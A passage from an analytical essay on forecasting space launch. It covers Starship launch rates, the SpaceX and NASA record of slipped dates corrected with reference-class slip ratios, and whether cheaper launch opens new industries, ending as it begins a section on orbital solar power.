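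No other satellite maker is close to these rates. According to SpaceX, its 3,100 satellites of 2025 were about five times as many as the second-largest network in low Earth orbit had active in total. Amazon Leo and the Chinese networks therefore each had at most about 620 active satellites when SpaceX filed its prospectus.

### How published rates mislead

SpaceX gives a figure of 70 satellites a week and "approximately 3,640 per year at full rate". The annual figure is the weekly average over five months multiplied by 52. It may prove right, but it is 17% more than the number of satellites SpaceX launched in 2025, and a forecast that treated it as actual output for a year would start too high.

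A single quarter can be a misleading guide to Starlink's yearly growth. Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth* reports that Starlink added 900 satellites in the third quarter of 2026, about 70 a week, or 3,600 a year at that rate. But the network had about 9,600 satellites at the end of March, so it must have grown by only about 600 in the second quarter. The two quarters together give a yearly rate of 3,000.

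The network also grows more slowly than the factory produces satellites, because old ones leave orbit. At lifetimes of three to five years, a factory making 70 satellites a week can sustain a network of between 11,000 and 18,000. Starlink is already at the bottom of that range. If the lifetime is closer to three years, replacing retired satellites will soon take up all of the factory's present output, and the network will stop growing.

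Capacity can sit unused for years. SpaceX says its boosters can make 40 flights, but for accounting purposes it assumes 25, partly because it expects Starship to take over their work and partly because some government contracts exclude boosters that have flown more than five times. Launch permits show this more clearly. The FAA raised the Starbase limit from five flights a year to 25 in May 2025, and in February 2026 it cleared up to 44 more from a pad in Florida, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*. The two sites together are now permitted up to 69 flights a year. Starship has never flown more than five times in a year, according to Rochefort's *Le projet géant d'Elon Musk* (2026), and it had flown only three times in 2026 by mid-October, so the permits were clearly not what limited it.

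FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) describes 456 launches a year as a maximum that sets the bounds of an environmental review, which makes it even less of a forecast. SpaceX would first increase to as many as 100 launches a year. It would move to the higher limit "within several years", launching only on weekdays, or seven times every four weekdays. Any increase beyond the reviewed number would need another review, so SpaceX has good reason to ask for more than it expects to use. The number also excludes SpaceX's planned launch site in Louisiana, so total Starship launches could exceed it.

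The FAA has not approved the request. Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026) gives 7 December 2026 as the deadline for comments on what the review should cover, and the draft review comes after that. The process could become much shorter under a proposed rule described in Johnson's *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too* (2026), which would let the agency waive requirements of 13 federal laws, including the one that calls for these reviews. Johnson also notes that the FAA's own projections of future launches range from 500 to 10,000 a year. If every launch were a full Starship, that would be 50,000 to a million tonnes a year.

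### How fast can production grow?

Going from five flights a year to 456 means doubling six and a half times. SpaceX's total tonnage grew 19-fold between 2019 and 2025, doubling every 17 months. If Starship flights grew at that pace from five in 2026, they would reach 456 in about 2035. Even with such remarkable growth, that would take about nine years, which is longer than most people mean by "several years".

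People who think industry can move faster often point to American aircraft production in the Second World War. Factories delivered roughly 2,100 military aircraft in 1939, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942 and 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled about every 11 months for five years. At that pace Starship would reach 456 flights in 2032. The mobilised economy also built complicated engines in huge numbers. Many of the aircraft had two or four engines, so the 17,784 Raptors of the no-reuse case would not have been a large order in 1944, at least in number of units.

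The comparison holds only in part. The United States already had an enormous car industry, and in early 1942 the government stopped civilian car production and moved the plants and their workers to war production. There is no comparable industry ready to switch to rockets, though a government that wanted them badly enough could redirect other manufacturers. The government also guaranteed to buy the aircraft, whereas SpaceX needs customers or a use of its own for every tonne it launches. Even with money and priority, new plants took years to reach high output. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in spring 1941, aiming for a bomber an hour, and got close to that only in 1944, when it built more than 400 a month.

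Growth also slowed as output became large. The number of aircraft built rose only about 12% from 1943 to 1944, partly because factories were moving to heavier bombers, so the slowdown is smaller when measured in tonnes. Extending the curve from 1942 would have produced a projection that was much too high.

The biggest difference is that a wartime aircraft could fly out of the factory and use any suitable airfield, while a Starship needs one of a handful of pads and a stretch of closed airspace. If SpaceX achieves full reuse, it will need only a few hundred new engines a year for 456 flights, and factory growth will hardly matter. The limit will then be how quickly crews can inspect, refuel and relaunch the vehicles. The relevant evidence for that is Falcon's record, not wartime production, and the average Falcon booster still waits 53 days between flights.

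### Applying the check to the cost projections

The table converts several tonnages into full Starships carrying 100 tonnes, and assumes that any reused stage makes 40 flights.

| Projection | Tonnes a year | Flights a year | Raptors a year if only boosters are reused | Raptors a year if both stages are reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terzi and Nicoli's central scenario, 2030 | 9,100 | 91 | 620 | 89 |
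| Terzi and Nicoli's central scenario, 2040 | 32,000 | 320 | 2,200 | 310 |
| SpaceX's goal for orbital computing | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 68,000 | 9,800 |
| $273 per kilogram by 2040 at a 21.2% learning rate | 6,000,000 | 60,000 | 410,000 | 59,000 |

Terzi and Nicoli's tonnages are well within planned launch capacity. Even the 2040 figure needs fewer flights than SpaceX has requested for one site, so the weak point of their projection remains the 61% learning rate. SpaceX's million tonnes a year would need 22 sites as busy as Starbase at the requested limit, and 27 new Raptors a day even with full reuse. This is physically possible, and the methane would be only about 1.5% of US gas production, but no launch company has grown on that scale. The last row would require an average of 164 flights a day over the years to 2040, while the industry managed fewer than one a day in 2025. Only an economy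 growing far faster than today's could support that rate.

Google's projection of $200 per kilogram by around 2035 holds up better than might be expected. It requires a total of 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tonnes each. If Starship flies five times in 2026 and its flights then grow as fast as SpaceX's tonnage did from 2019 to 2025, it would pass that total in early 2037. The present 100-tonne design would carry the same tonnage by about 2038. But these dates depend on Google's original curve. Restarting the curve from SpaceX's March 2026 total raises the requirement to 6.8 million tonnes, which would take 75 years to launch from Starbase at its requested limit, even at 200 tonnes a flight.

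## Correcting announced dates for delay

Forecasts for rockets that don't work yet usually start from a date given by the company or agency building them, and those dates are nearly always too early. The standard correction is to compare the project with a reference class. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in the 1970s. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later developed it into a procedure known as reference-class forecasting:

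1. Choose a reference class of past projects, ideally before looking at how late each one was.
2. Work out each project's slip ratio, the time it took divided by the time its planners announced.
3. Multiply the new project's announced duration by the whole set of ratios, which gives a range of dates instead of one.

Suppose five past projects have slip ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, and a company announces a four-year plan. The median ratio gives eight years, but one project in five took six times as long as planned, which here would mean 24 years. The average ratio gives 11 years, but that figure alone doesn't show how wide the range is.

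Unfinished projects have to stay in the reference class, or the record will look better than it was. A project that is late but still running has a minimum slip ratio, which rises every month. A cancelled project counts as never finishing.

### Mars pledges

Mars One, a Dutch venture, announced in 2012 that it would land four settlers on Mars in 2023 and pay for the mission largely by selling broadcasting rights. By the end of 2016 it had postponed the landing to 2032, which was 16 years away instead of the original 11. Its commercial arm went bankrupt in January 2019, and it never built a spacecraft.

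SpaceX announced in April 2016 that it would land an uncrewed capsule, Red Dragon, on Mars as soon as 2018. It moved the flight to 2020 and then, in July 2017, gave up the landing method the project depended on.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said in June 2016 that people would probably leave for Mars in 2024. In September 2017 he added that at least two cargo ships would land there in 2022, a date he called aspirational. No Starship has left Earth orbit. Opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every 26 months, and the ship needs refuelling in orbit, which SpaceX has not yet demonstrated. With the late-2026 opportunity gone, cargo can't realistically land before 2029, so the slip ratio for the 2022 target will be at least 2.2. In February 2026 Musk said SpaceX would concentrate on the Moon first and start building on Mars in five to seven years. Even if he keeps to that schedule,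 the ratio will be between 2.6 and 3.

### The Space Launch System and Artemis

The Space Launch System, or SLS, is NASA's heavy rocket for Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. A law signed in October 2010 set NASA the goal of having the rocket operational by the end of 2016, 6.2 years later. SLS first flew in November 2022, 12.1 years after the signing, which gives a slip ratio of 1.9.

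Politicians chose that date, but in August 2014, after a formal review, NASA itself committed to a first flight by November 2018 and put the chance of meeting its plan at 70%. The flight took 8.2 years from that commitment instead of 4.3, again a ratio of 1.9. NASA did better with Orion, the capsule that SLS carries. In 2015 it promised to fly a crew by April 2023, and the Artemis II astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026, a ratio of 1.4.

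NASA's inspector general reported in 2020 that SLS had also overrun its development budget by at least 33%. In 2023 the same office found that contracts for the rocket's boosters and main engines had grown from $7 billion over 14 years to at least $13.1 billion over nearly 25. The cost grew roughly in proportion to the duration because a late programme has to keep paying its workforce.

The size of a cost overrun depends on the budget it is measured against. In 2019 NASA put the growth in SLS development cost at about 15%, while the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated 29%. The figures differed because NASA had moved $782 million of costs to later missions without lowering its baseline budget.

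Dates can mislead in the same way when a mission keeps its name but changes its goal. In 2019 the US government set 2024 as the deadline for landing astronauts on the Moon, and NASA assigned the landing to Artemis III. In February 2026 NASA changed Artemis III to a test of docking with commercial landers. The test is now due in mid-2027, according to *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (Aerospace America, 2026). *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026) reports that NASA's administrator called summer 2027 the "best-case scenario". A forecaster who tracked the mission's name would record the 2024 promise as met about three years late when Artemis III flies, though nobody will have landed.

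NASA now aims to land on the Moon in 2028, according to Dodson's *NASA to Discuss Artemis Acceleration, Status of Upcoming Moon Missions* (2026). It will wait for test results before choosing between SpaceX's lander and Blue Origin's, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). If NASA lands in 2028, the slip ratio for the promised 2024 landing will be between 1.5 and 1.7.

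### Starship's promised dates

On 28 September 2019, Musk said Starship would try to reach orbit in less than six months. It reached orbit exactly seven years later, a slip ratio of 14. This somewhat overstates the delay because, as Foust (2026) explains in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, SpaceX deliberately kept the first 13 flights just short of orbit. The third flight, in March 2024, came close to orbital speed, and counting it as reaching orbit would lower the ratio to 9. In February 2022, Musk was highly confident that Starship would reach orbit that year. Measured from that forecast, the slip ratio is about 5.

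In June 2019 a SpaceX sales executive expected Starship to carry its first commercial payload in 2021. Starship did not release a working payload of any kind until September 2026, when it released 26 Starlink satellites. SpaceX says a Starship will eventually carry 60, so it has not yet demonstrated the full payload capacity. A NASA official said in late 2024 that two Starships would test refuelling in orbit around March 2025, but they have not yet done so.

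The table lists these promises and three more from SpaceX, ordered by how much time each one allowed. If a promise gave only a year, the table uses the end of that year as the deadline.

| Promise | Made | Time allowed | Time taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starships transfer propellant in orbit | late 2024 | 5 months | not yet | over 5 |
| Starship reaches orbit | Sept 2019 | 6 months | 7 years | 14 |
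| A Falcon 9 booster flies twice within 24 hours | May 2018 | 20 months | not yet | over 5 |
| Starship delivers a working payload | June 2019 | 2.5 years | 7.3 years | 2.9 |
| Red Dragon lands on Mars | Apr 2016 | 2.7 years | dropped in 2017 | never |
| Falcon Heavy flies | Apr 2011 | 2.7 years | 6.8 years | 2.5 |
| Crew Dragon carries astronauts | Sept 2014 | 3.3 years | 5.7 years | 1.7 |
| Starships land cargo on Mars | Sept 2017 | 5.3 years | not yet | over 2.2 |
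| SLS flies | Oct 2010 | 6.2 years | 12.1 years | 1.9 |
| Orion carries a crew | Sept 2015 | 7.6 years | 10.5 years | 1.4 |
| Mars One lands settlers | 2012 | 11 years | bankrupt in 2019 | never |

The median slip ratio is at least 2.9. Eleven promises are far too few for precise odds, and the sample is not random, because people remember famous misses better than promises that came true. Still, excluding the two abandoned projects, all three promises that allowed less than two years have ratios above 5, while the finished projects that allowed more than three years have ratios below 2. One likely reason for the difference is that a failed test or a redesign adds about the same number of months whether the plan was for six months or six years. A forecaster should therefore compare a new promise mainly with others that allowed a similar amount of time.

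### Daily Starship flights in 2027

On 4 August 2026, in SpaceX's first earnings call as a listed company, Musk said that the company would probably be making at least one Starship flight a day within about a year (Wall 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)*). Applying the slip ratios to those 12 months gives these dates:

| Slip ratio | Taken from | Daily flights begin |
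|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | SLS | mid-2028 |
| 2.9 | Median of the table (a minimum) | mid-2029 |
| 5 | Minimum for the promises that allowed under two years | August 2031 |
| 14 | Starship's first orbit | 2040 |

The later dates fit better with the production check, which put a similar launch rate in 2032 at the earliest. Musk's date requires the number of flights to double every two months.

Two other predictions from the same call can already be checked. Musk said that Flight 14 was tentatively set for the end of August and would include the first attempt to catch the upper stage at the launch tower. It flew on 28 September, 55 days after the call instead of 27. SpaceX postponed the catch to the next flight and succeeded on 14 November, 102 days after the call. The slip ratios are 2.0 and 3.8, for steps that were much closer to completion than daily flights.

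Starship is still far from daily reuse. According to *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall 2026), SpaceX has reflown Starship boosters only twice, and the faster reflight came 131 days after the booster's previous flight. At that pace, launching daily would require 131 boosters. SpaceX has never reflown an upper stage. In September, Musk expected to refly both stages at the end of 2026 or, more likely, early in 2027, which would leave only months to go from a first reflight to daily reflights.

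A daily schedule would also exhaust the launch permits. SpaceX is now permitted to launch Starship 69 times a year from Texas and Florida, enough for ten weeks of daily flights. It has applied for up to 76 more a year from another Florida pad, according to *SpaceX aiming for up to 76 Starship launches a year in Florida* (Bower, 2026). If the FAA granted that and the first phase of the Texas expansion, the total would be 220, which might allow seven months of daily flights. A full year would require the later increase to 456.

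Daily flights in 2027 are therefore very unlikely. Without a large contribution from AI, the early to middle 2030s are a more reasonable central guess. Musk's target of 10,000 launches a year by 2030, also reported by Wall, needs at least as much correction. Counting from November 2026, the SLS ratio moves the target to 2034, and the table's median moves it to 2038 or later.

### Late is not the same as never

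SpaceX has often missed its dates but still done what competitors thought unrealistic. In 2013 an executive at Arianespace, then the leading seller of commercial launches, said that SpaceX was selling a dream. SpaceX landed its first booster in 2015 and reflew one in 2017, and it now dominates the launch business. Falcon Heavy eventually flew, more than four years late. Musk gave the November attempt to catch the upper stage a 50–60% chance of success, and it worked the first time.

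SpaceX also keeps to its dates much better once a rocket is in regular service. Musk aimed for 60 Falcon launches in 2022 and the company made 61; for 2023 he aimed for 100 and it made 96. Starship's daily launch rate still depends on reuse that nobody has demonstrated. Once SpaceX routinely reflies both stages, someone who expects fast growth will have a good argument for treating that rate like the Falcon targets, since it measures how often a rocket flies and not whether it works. SpaceX does seem to expect an early changeover to Starship, since in August it ended Starlink launches on Falcon 9 from Florida, as Foust reports.

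But SpaceX is the company that succeeded, and a record made up only of its projects leaves out the firms that ran out of money. It's better to estimate separately whether a project will ever finish and how late it will be if it does:

P(done by date t) = p · F(t)

Here p is the probability that the project is ever completed, and F(t) is the share of completed projects whose slip ratio would put them before date t. Suppose a forecaster gives daily Starship flights an 80% chance of ever happening and expects half of completed projects to have a slip ratio of 5 or less, which corresponds to daily flights by August 2031. The chance of daily flights by then is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A forecaster impressed by SpaceX's record could raise p to 95% without trusting the announced date. If F(t) stays the same, the chance by August 2031 rises only to about 48%.

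### Which delays would AI shorten?

Slip ratios measure how late projects were without explaining why, and AI would affect some causes of delay much more than others.

Mars One failed for lack of money, and better engineering advice would not have provided the billions it needed. SpaceX, by contrast, spent $3 billion developing Starship in 2025, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026), and still had three test failures in a row that year. AI could reduce delays like Starship's by making engineering cheaper or investors richer, but a government programme like SLS would still depend on yearly budgets.

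AI should help most with redesign. SpaceX changed Starship's diameter in 2017 and switched its structure from carbon fibre to steel about a year later. AI engineers could compare such options much faster and might find the better one before anyone builds the worse one. They might also keep finding improvements, which would tempt managers to restart a design that was nearly ready.

After a failed test, AI could search the flight data for the cause in hours instead of weeks, but the company would still have to build and test the next vehicle.

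Licensing involves paperwork, which AI can write and check quickly, and waiting, including for comment periods to end. The FAA has already extended the comment period on the Texas expansion by a week. Faster analysis doesn't shorten these periods, though a change in the rules could.

Optimism makes the announced date too early without necessarily slowing the work. An AI planner that set realistic dates could bring the slip ratio close to 1 without making any rocket fly sooner. A falling slip ratio is therefore poor evidence that development has sped up.

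For the same reason, slip ratios from programmes run by people may not carry over to programmes run by AI. Suppose 40% of the 12.1 years SLS took went on design, analysis and paperwork, and AI does this part ten times as fast. The project would then take 7.7 years, and its slip ratio against the original 6.2-year plan would drop from 1.9 to 1.2. But planners with such AI would announce an earlier date. If they shortened the plan by the same proportion, to 4.0 years, the ratio would still be 1.9. If they assumed everything would go ten times as fast, they would announce seven and a half months, and the ratio would be more than 12.

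The first AI-run space projects could miss their announced dates by more than today's projects do, even if they finish sooner, because planners will have no record of which steps AI speeds up. Today's delay ratios are a sound way to correct announced dates for projects run mostly by people. For later projects, a forecaster would do better to estimate each step separately and keep the old ratios for steps that AI leaves unchanged, such as waiting for a licence.

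## Testing claims that a lower launch price opens new industries

A rocket that arrives on time still needs something to carry. Forecasters often supply the cargo by naming a threshold price, the launch price below which they expect a given space business to become profitable. *Space Tourism the Surprising New Industry* makes a typical claim, that an enormous market "will grow explosively once launch costs are reduced". A threshold comes from simple arithmetic:

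p* = (R − K) / m

Here p* is the threshold price, R is the revenue a business expects from a satellite or factory over its life, K is every cost except launch, including a return for investors, and m is the mass it has to launch. If a 5-tonne satellite would earn $100 million and have $95 million in non-launch costs, the threshold is $1,000 per kilogram. That threshold drops to $50 if the non-launch costs turn out 5% higher, and doubles to $2,000 if revenue turns out 5% higher.

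The threshold is so unstable because launch makes up only 5% of this business's costs. Anyone who says cheaper launch will open an industry is assuming that launch is a large share of its costs, which hasn't been true for most satellites so far.

### When launch is a small part of the bill

NASA's *Space Shuttle* (1972), a fact sheet arguing for the reusable spaceplane, compared the cost of flying about 500 missions between 1979 and 1990 with and without the shuttle. The middle column below shows a hypothetical case in which only launch gets cheaper.

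| Billions of dollars | Existing rockets | Cheaper launch only | Shuttle, as NASA forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 11.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Payloads | 29.8 | 29.8 | 22.6 |
| Total | 40.8 | 35.6 | 28.4 |

Nearly halving the launch bill saves only 13% of the total cost, and even free launches would save just 27%. More than half of NASA's forecast saving came from cheaper payloads, because astronauts would repair satellites or bring them home for reuse, and designers could use heavier, simpler parts. Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) also found that the main saving came from payloads in their NASA-funded study, *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*. In *Space Shuttle*, Theurer (1976) recalled that as a Shuttle planner he was surprised to learn that a satellite costing $1,000 per pound to launch could easily have cost $10,000 per pound to develop and build.

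Launch is an even smaller share of what the final customer pays. Webber put it at 0.7% of the price of satellite television (*ASCENT Study Final Report*, 2003) and 2% of the price of an intercontinental phone call routed by satellite (*Lessons of ASCENT*, 2003). Even free launch would cut the price of that call by only 2%, too little to make people call more.

### Price elasticity of demand

Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. It is normally negative, since people buy more when the price falls. If the elasticity ε is constant, quantity and total spending change like this:

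Q / Q₀ = (P / P₀)^ε  and  S / S₀ = (P / P₀)^(1 + ε)

P is the price, Q the quantity and S the spending, and the zeros mark values before the change. If the launch price halves and the elasticity is −0.5, tonnage rises by 41% and total spending on launch falls by 29%. At −1, tonnage doubles and spending stays the same. At −2, tonnage quadruples and spending doubles. A price cut therefore raises spending only if demand is elastic, meaning that the elasticity exceeds 1 in absolute value.

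As long as satellite designs stay the same, the elasticity of launch demand is roughly launch's share of the product's cost times the elasticity of demand for the product. With a 10% share, even a strong customer response to the product's price, an elasticity of −2, gives a launch elasticity of only −0.2. The assumption about design is the weak point, because cheap launch lets engineers build heavier and cheaper satellites, which adds tonnage and lowers the product's other costs.

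Webber's figures come from a 20-month study of 26 markets by the consultancy Futron for NASA. The study found that a 75% price cut would not double the number of launches after twenty years. That corresponds to a price elasticity weaker than −0.5, and total spending on launches would fall by more than half.

### What the Shuttle promised

In 1972 NASA expected a Shuttle launch to cost $10–13 million (roughly $55–70 million in 2010 dollars) with the solid-fuel boosters it later chose. Pielke (2011) put the actual average from 1982 to 2010 at about $1.2 billion, some 20 times as much. According to Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011), NASA had talked of 48 flights a year but managed about four. The Shuttle had made 38 flights by the end of 1990, compared with the roughly 500 that NASA had assumed in its fact sheet.

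The Shuttle's low flight rate caused much of its high cost. Hanushek (1985), testifying for the Congressional Budget Office, estimated the full cost at $150 million per flight if NASA flew 24 times a year and $258 million if it flew 12 times, in 1982 dollars. An additional flight cost about $42 million, less than twice NASA's original forecast after adjusting for inflation. Hanushek said the programme had fallen behind schedule and the market had proved "substantially smaller than expected", so NASA spread its costs over fewer flights and raised its price from $38 million to $71 million. NASA had needed frequent flights to keep its price low, but it was relying on that low price to attract enough customers to fly frequently.

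GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) had warned that the assumed number of missions would matter more than the hardware. Within about a year, NASA had raised its assumption from 581 flights to 779, and its forecast saving had grown from $5.2 billion to $16 billion. NASA also advertised a launch cost of $160 per pound, which assumed a full load on every flight and left out development costs. The planned payloads would fill only about 12% of the Shuttle's capacity on average. Using those payloads and including development costs, GAO calculated $3,500 per pound for the Shuttle and $3,100 for existing rockets.

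The Shuttle's launch price never fell, so we can't learn from it how most customers would have responded to cheap launch. But Hanushek noted that NASA gave young industries such as materials processing and drug manufacture free or very cheap flights, below any price threshold for opening a new industry. McDonnell Douglas used Shuttle flights to purify a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells, but its drug-company partner left in 1985, when genetic engineering offered a way to make the hormone on the ground. No orbital drug industry followed, though this doesn't prove that cheap, frequent access would have failed, because flights were rare and the Challenger accident soon interrupted them.

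### The 1994 thresholds

By the early 1990s many people in the industry believed that a tenfold cut in launch prices would set off a space industrial revolution. Six large aerospace companies, working with NASA, examined this idea in the *Commercial Space Transportation Study* (1994). The study described it as often stated but never proved. The companies estimated how many flights a new rocket would win at different prices, and how much it would have to earn to repay a $5 billion investment with a 20% annual return.

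| | $1,000 per pound | $600 per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket's capacity | 30,000 pounds | 55,000 pounds |
| Flights a year | 38 | 70 |
| Revenue per flight | $30 million | $33 million |
| Needed per flight to repay investors | $70 million | $35 million |

Yearly revenue roughly doubles at the lower price, from $1.1 billion to $2.3 billion, which looks like elastic demand, although the second rocket is also much bigger. When demand is elastic, a price cut increases a launch company's revenue, but the additional flights also cost money. In this case, neither rocket could repay its investors even if flying it cost nothing. The study's final chapter says that the companies had not managed to prove that demand was elastic enough for a fully commercial rocket. The *Commercial Space Transportation Study* found that government missions, a large part of the market, were not very sensitive to launch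 cost because payloads dominated their budgets.

Later writers stated the result more firmly. AS&T's *Future Space Transportation Study* (2000) reported that the 1994 study had found demand inelastic above about $600 per pound and elastic below that price. AS&T said its own work supported this finding, but that work had covered only about a fifth of the possible markets and lacked the data to draw a demand curve.

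Webber rejected the idea of a "magic number", a single launch price that would open new markets, partly because customers in different markets already paid very different prices. The Futron study forecast 70 to 80 launches a year for two decades and identified tourism as the only new market large enough to bring growth. Launches stayed below 100 a year until 2018, then rose to 325 in 2025. The growth came mainly from satellite networks, and tourism contributed almost nothing. The sceptics were right that existing customers would barely respond to price, but they did not foresee that a launch company would itself become a new customer by launching its own satellite network.

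### Phone networks, tourists and orbital factories

In the 1990s, launch companies expected a boom from networks of satellites in low orbit. Iridium planned 66 satellites for mobile phones. Teledesic first proposed 840 for internet access, and later 288. According to AS&T, start-ups such as Kistler Aerospace and Rotary Rocket relied almost entirely on these networks to attract investors.

Iridium placed 72 satellites in orbit on 15 rockets in about a year. It began service in November 1998 and went bankrupt nine months later. It had tens of thousands of subscribers but needed hundreds of thousands, because ordinary mobile phone networks had taken most of its market. Its launches probably cost about $1 billion out of more than $5 billion, so free launches would not have saved it. Teledesic launched one test satellite and stopped work in 2002, and neither Kistler nor Rotary ever reached orbit.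 Expected launch demand had risen and collapsed with little change in launch prices. In its *Final Report* (2002), the Commission on the Future of the United States Aerospace Industry still expected much cheaper launch to reverse the decline.

Tourism forecasts relied heavily on surveys. AS&T cited one that predicted 10,000 orbital tourists a year at $400,000 each, a $4 billion business. *Space Tourism* describes older studies that predicted hundreds of thousands a year at $10,000 to $100,000, and doubts that survey answers predict ticket sales. Demand at these prices remains untested because ticket prices rose. The first orbital tourist paid about $20 million in 2001, and seats on a private flight to the International Space Station in 2022 cost about $55 million each.

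AS&T interviewed possible manufacturing customers and found microchips much less promising. Chipmakers had little use for the clean vacuum of space because about 95% of contamination came from their own tools. They were interested in an orbital laboratory at up to $20 million per flight, but only if they could use it at least monthly, so a lower launch price without frequent flights would have been worth little to them.

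### Falcon 9 and Starlink

Starlink is the best evidence that some industries become viable only below a certain launch price. SpaceX launched 1,900 tonnes of its own payload in 2025. At the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, those launches would have cost $35 billion, three times the $11.4 billion in revenue that SpaceX reports for its connectivity business, which is mostly Starlink. At $2,700 per kilogram, they would have cost $5.1 billion.

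The same accounts allow a rough estimate of the highest launch price Starlink could pay. The connectivity business had about $3 billion left in 2025 after operating costs and capital spending. In 2020 a SpaceX executive said that a flight with a reused booster cost the company $28 million. If that still holds, and capital spending includes launches at cost, the 122 flights SpaceX made for itself cost $3.4 billion. Starlink could then have spent up to $6.4 billion on launches, or about $3,400 per kilogram, without running short of cash. At the list price of $70 million per flight, it would have paid about $4,500 per kilogram. A network of this size therefore seems able to cover its costs if it launches at SpaceX's cost, but not at the price SpaceX charges others.

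Starlink needed cheap launch, but it also needed mass-produced satellites, affordable antennas and millions of households with poor internet access. SpaceX describes Starlink as a product of reusable rockets, but Musk announced the network in January 2015, eleven months before the first booster landing. SpaceX was betting on a launch price that it expected to achieve itself, whereas the usual account assumes that the price falls below a threshold first and the new industry follows.

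Outside buyers, who account for only about a seventh of SpaceX's tonnage, have responded much less. At least 16 of the 43 Falcon flights for these buyers in 2025 were for the US government: 11 national security missions and five flights to the International Space Station. SpaceX's revenue from launch and spacecraft services for customers was $4.1 billion, little more than a third of its connectivity revenue.

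SpaceX now launches more tonnage for customers, but price probably isn't the main reason. It launched 121 tonnes in 2019, including some early Starlink satellites, and 312 tonnes for customers alone in 2025. Over those years its list price fell only about 10% after inflation. If price explained all the growth, the price elasticity of demand would be around −9, which is not believable. SpaceX also won customers from rivals, particularly after Russian rockets left the Western market in 2022.

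Falcon 9 also offers a partial test of the old thresholds. The 1994 figures of $1,000 and $600 per pound are about $5,000 and $3,000 per kilogram in today's dollars. Falcon 9's full-load list price of $3,200 per kilogram is well below the first and close to the second. The test is only partial because few customers pay so little. Outside customers' payloads averaged about seven tonnes per flight in 2025, partly because many go to higher orbits. At that average, the price works out at nearly $10,000 per kilogram. But the small payloads also show that most outside customers don't have enough to fill the rocket.

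Starlink's growth can't be used to estimate a general price elasticity of launch demand either. One very large project's demand for launches jumps when the project becomes profitable and may hardly respond to price before or after that. Halving launch costs again would raise Starlink's profits, but it wouldn't double the number of households that want satellite internet.

### Questions for a new threshold claim

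- **What share of the total cost is launch?** If it is 10%, someone has to explain how a cheaper rocket will also make the other 90% cheaper.
- **Which price does the threshold refer to?** A full load at list price, a partial load and the operator's own cost can differ several-fold. The year's dollars and the destination orbit matter too.
- **Has anyone already paid less than that?** Free Shuttle flights failed to create an orbital drug industry, so a new claim should identify what has changed since.
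- **What will the competitor on Earth charge by then?** Ground-based phone networks and genetic engineering both improved while their orbital rivals were being developed.
- **Who has agreed to buy?** A signed contract is much better evidence than a survey, or than an assumption that 1% of some huge industry will move to orbit.
- **Does the low price itself depend on the new demand?** If so, the forecast needs a buyer who will pay for the early, expensive flights, as SpaceX did for Starlink.

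Some claims that a certain launch price would open a new industry were wrong for hand-built satellites but could become right in an AI-run economy. Suppose a satellite business spends $10 million on launch and $90 million on everything else, and AI and robots cut the other costs by 90%. Launch is then $10 million out of $19 million, or 53%, so halving the launch price would save 26% of the total instead of 5%. A much richer economy would also buy more satellite services and space travel at any given price.

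AI would lower costs on Earth as well as in space. If robots could lay fibre-optic cable for a tenth of today's cost, satellite internet would lose customers even as satellites got cheaper. Additional demand for launch would have to come from something that orbit provides better or that Earth runs short of, such as sites and permits for power plants. Orbital power and computing are the main candidates, and each needs its own calculation of the launch price at which it becomes viable.

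A company or government that owned the AI, the robots and the rockets could supply the missing demand itself, without outside buyers. SpaceX is already its own customer for Starlink launches, and plans to be for computing satellites from as early as 2028. Past elasticities would be a poor guide to how much such an owner would launch. A forecaster would need to know what the owner wanted to put in orbit, and whether the same robots could build an equivalent more cheaply on the ground.

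## Working out the launch cost at which orbital solar power and computing pay

Space-based solar power means generating electricity in orbit and beaming it to receivers on Earth. An orbital data center uses the electricity in orbit and sends down only data. Both need so much hardware that launch can be most of the total cost, which was rarely true of earlier satellite businesses. A threshold launch price therefore makes more sense for them than for those businesses, though it still depends on every other input to the calculation.

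Launch adds this much to the cost of a kilowatt-hour:

c = 1,000 · p / (w · h)

Here p is the price of delivering a kilogram to the orbit where the hardware works, w is the watts per kilogram that reach the user, and h is the hardware's lifetime in hours of full output. At 100 watts per kilogram, ten years of unbroken output yields 8,760 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram launched. A launch price of $1,000 per kilogram then adds 11 cents to each kilowatt-hour. Doubling the watts per kilogram or the lifetime saves as much as halving the launch price.

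The formula leaves out interest. Investors pay for the launch at the start but get the electricity over the following years, so they value later output less. Fifteen years of output is worth only as much to them as 5.6 years' output delivered today if they want a 20% yearly return, or 8.7 years' output if they want 9.1%.

### The 1970s design

The US Department of Energy (DOE) and NASA set out the first detailed design in their *Satellite Power System Concept Development and Evaluation Program Reference System Report* (1979). Each satellite would measure 10 by 5 km, deliver 5 gigawatts and sit in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where it would stay above the same point on the equator. DOE and NASA assumed that builders would add two satellites a year from 2000 until the total reached 300 gigawatts, and that no launches would fail. They included no margin for cost overruns.

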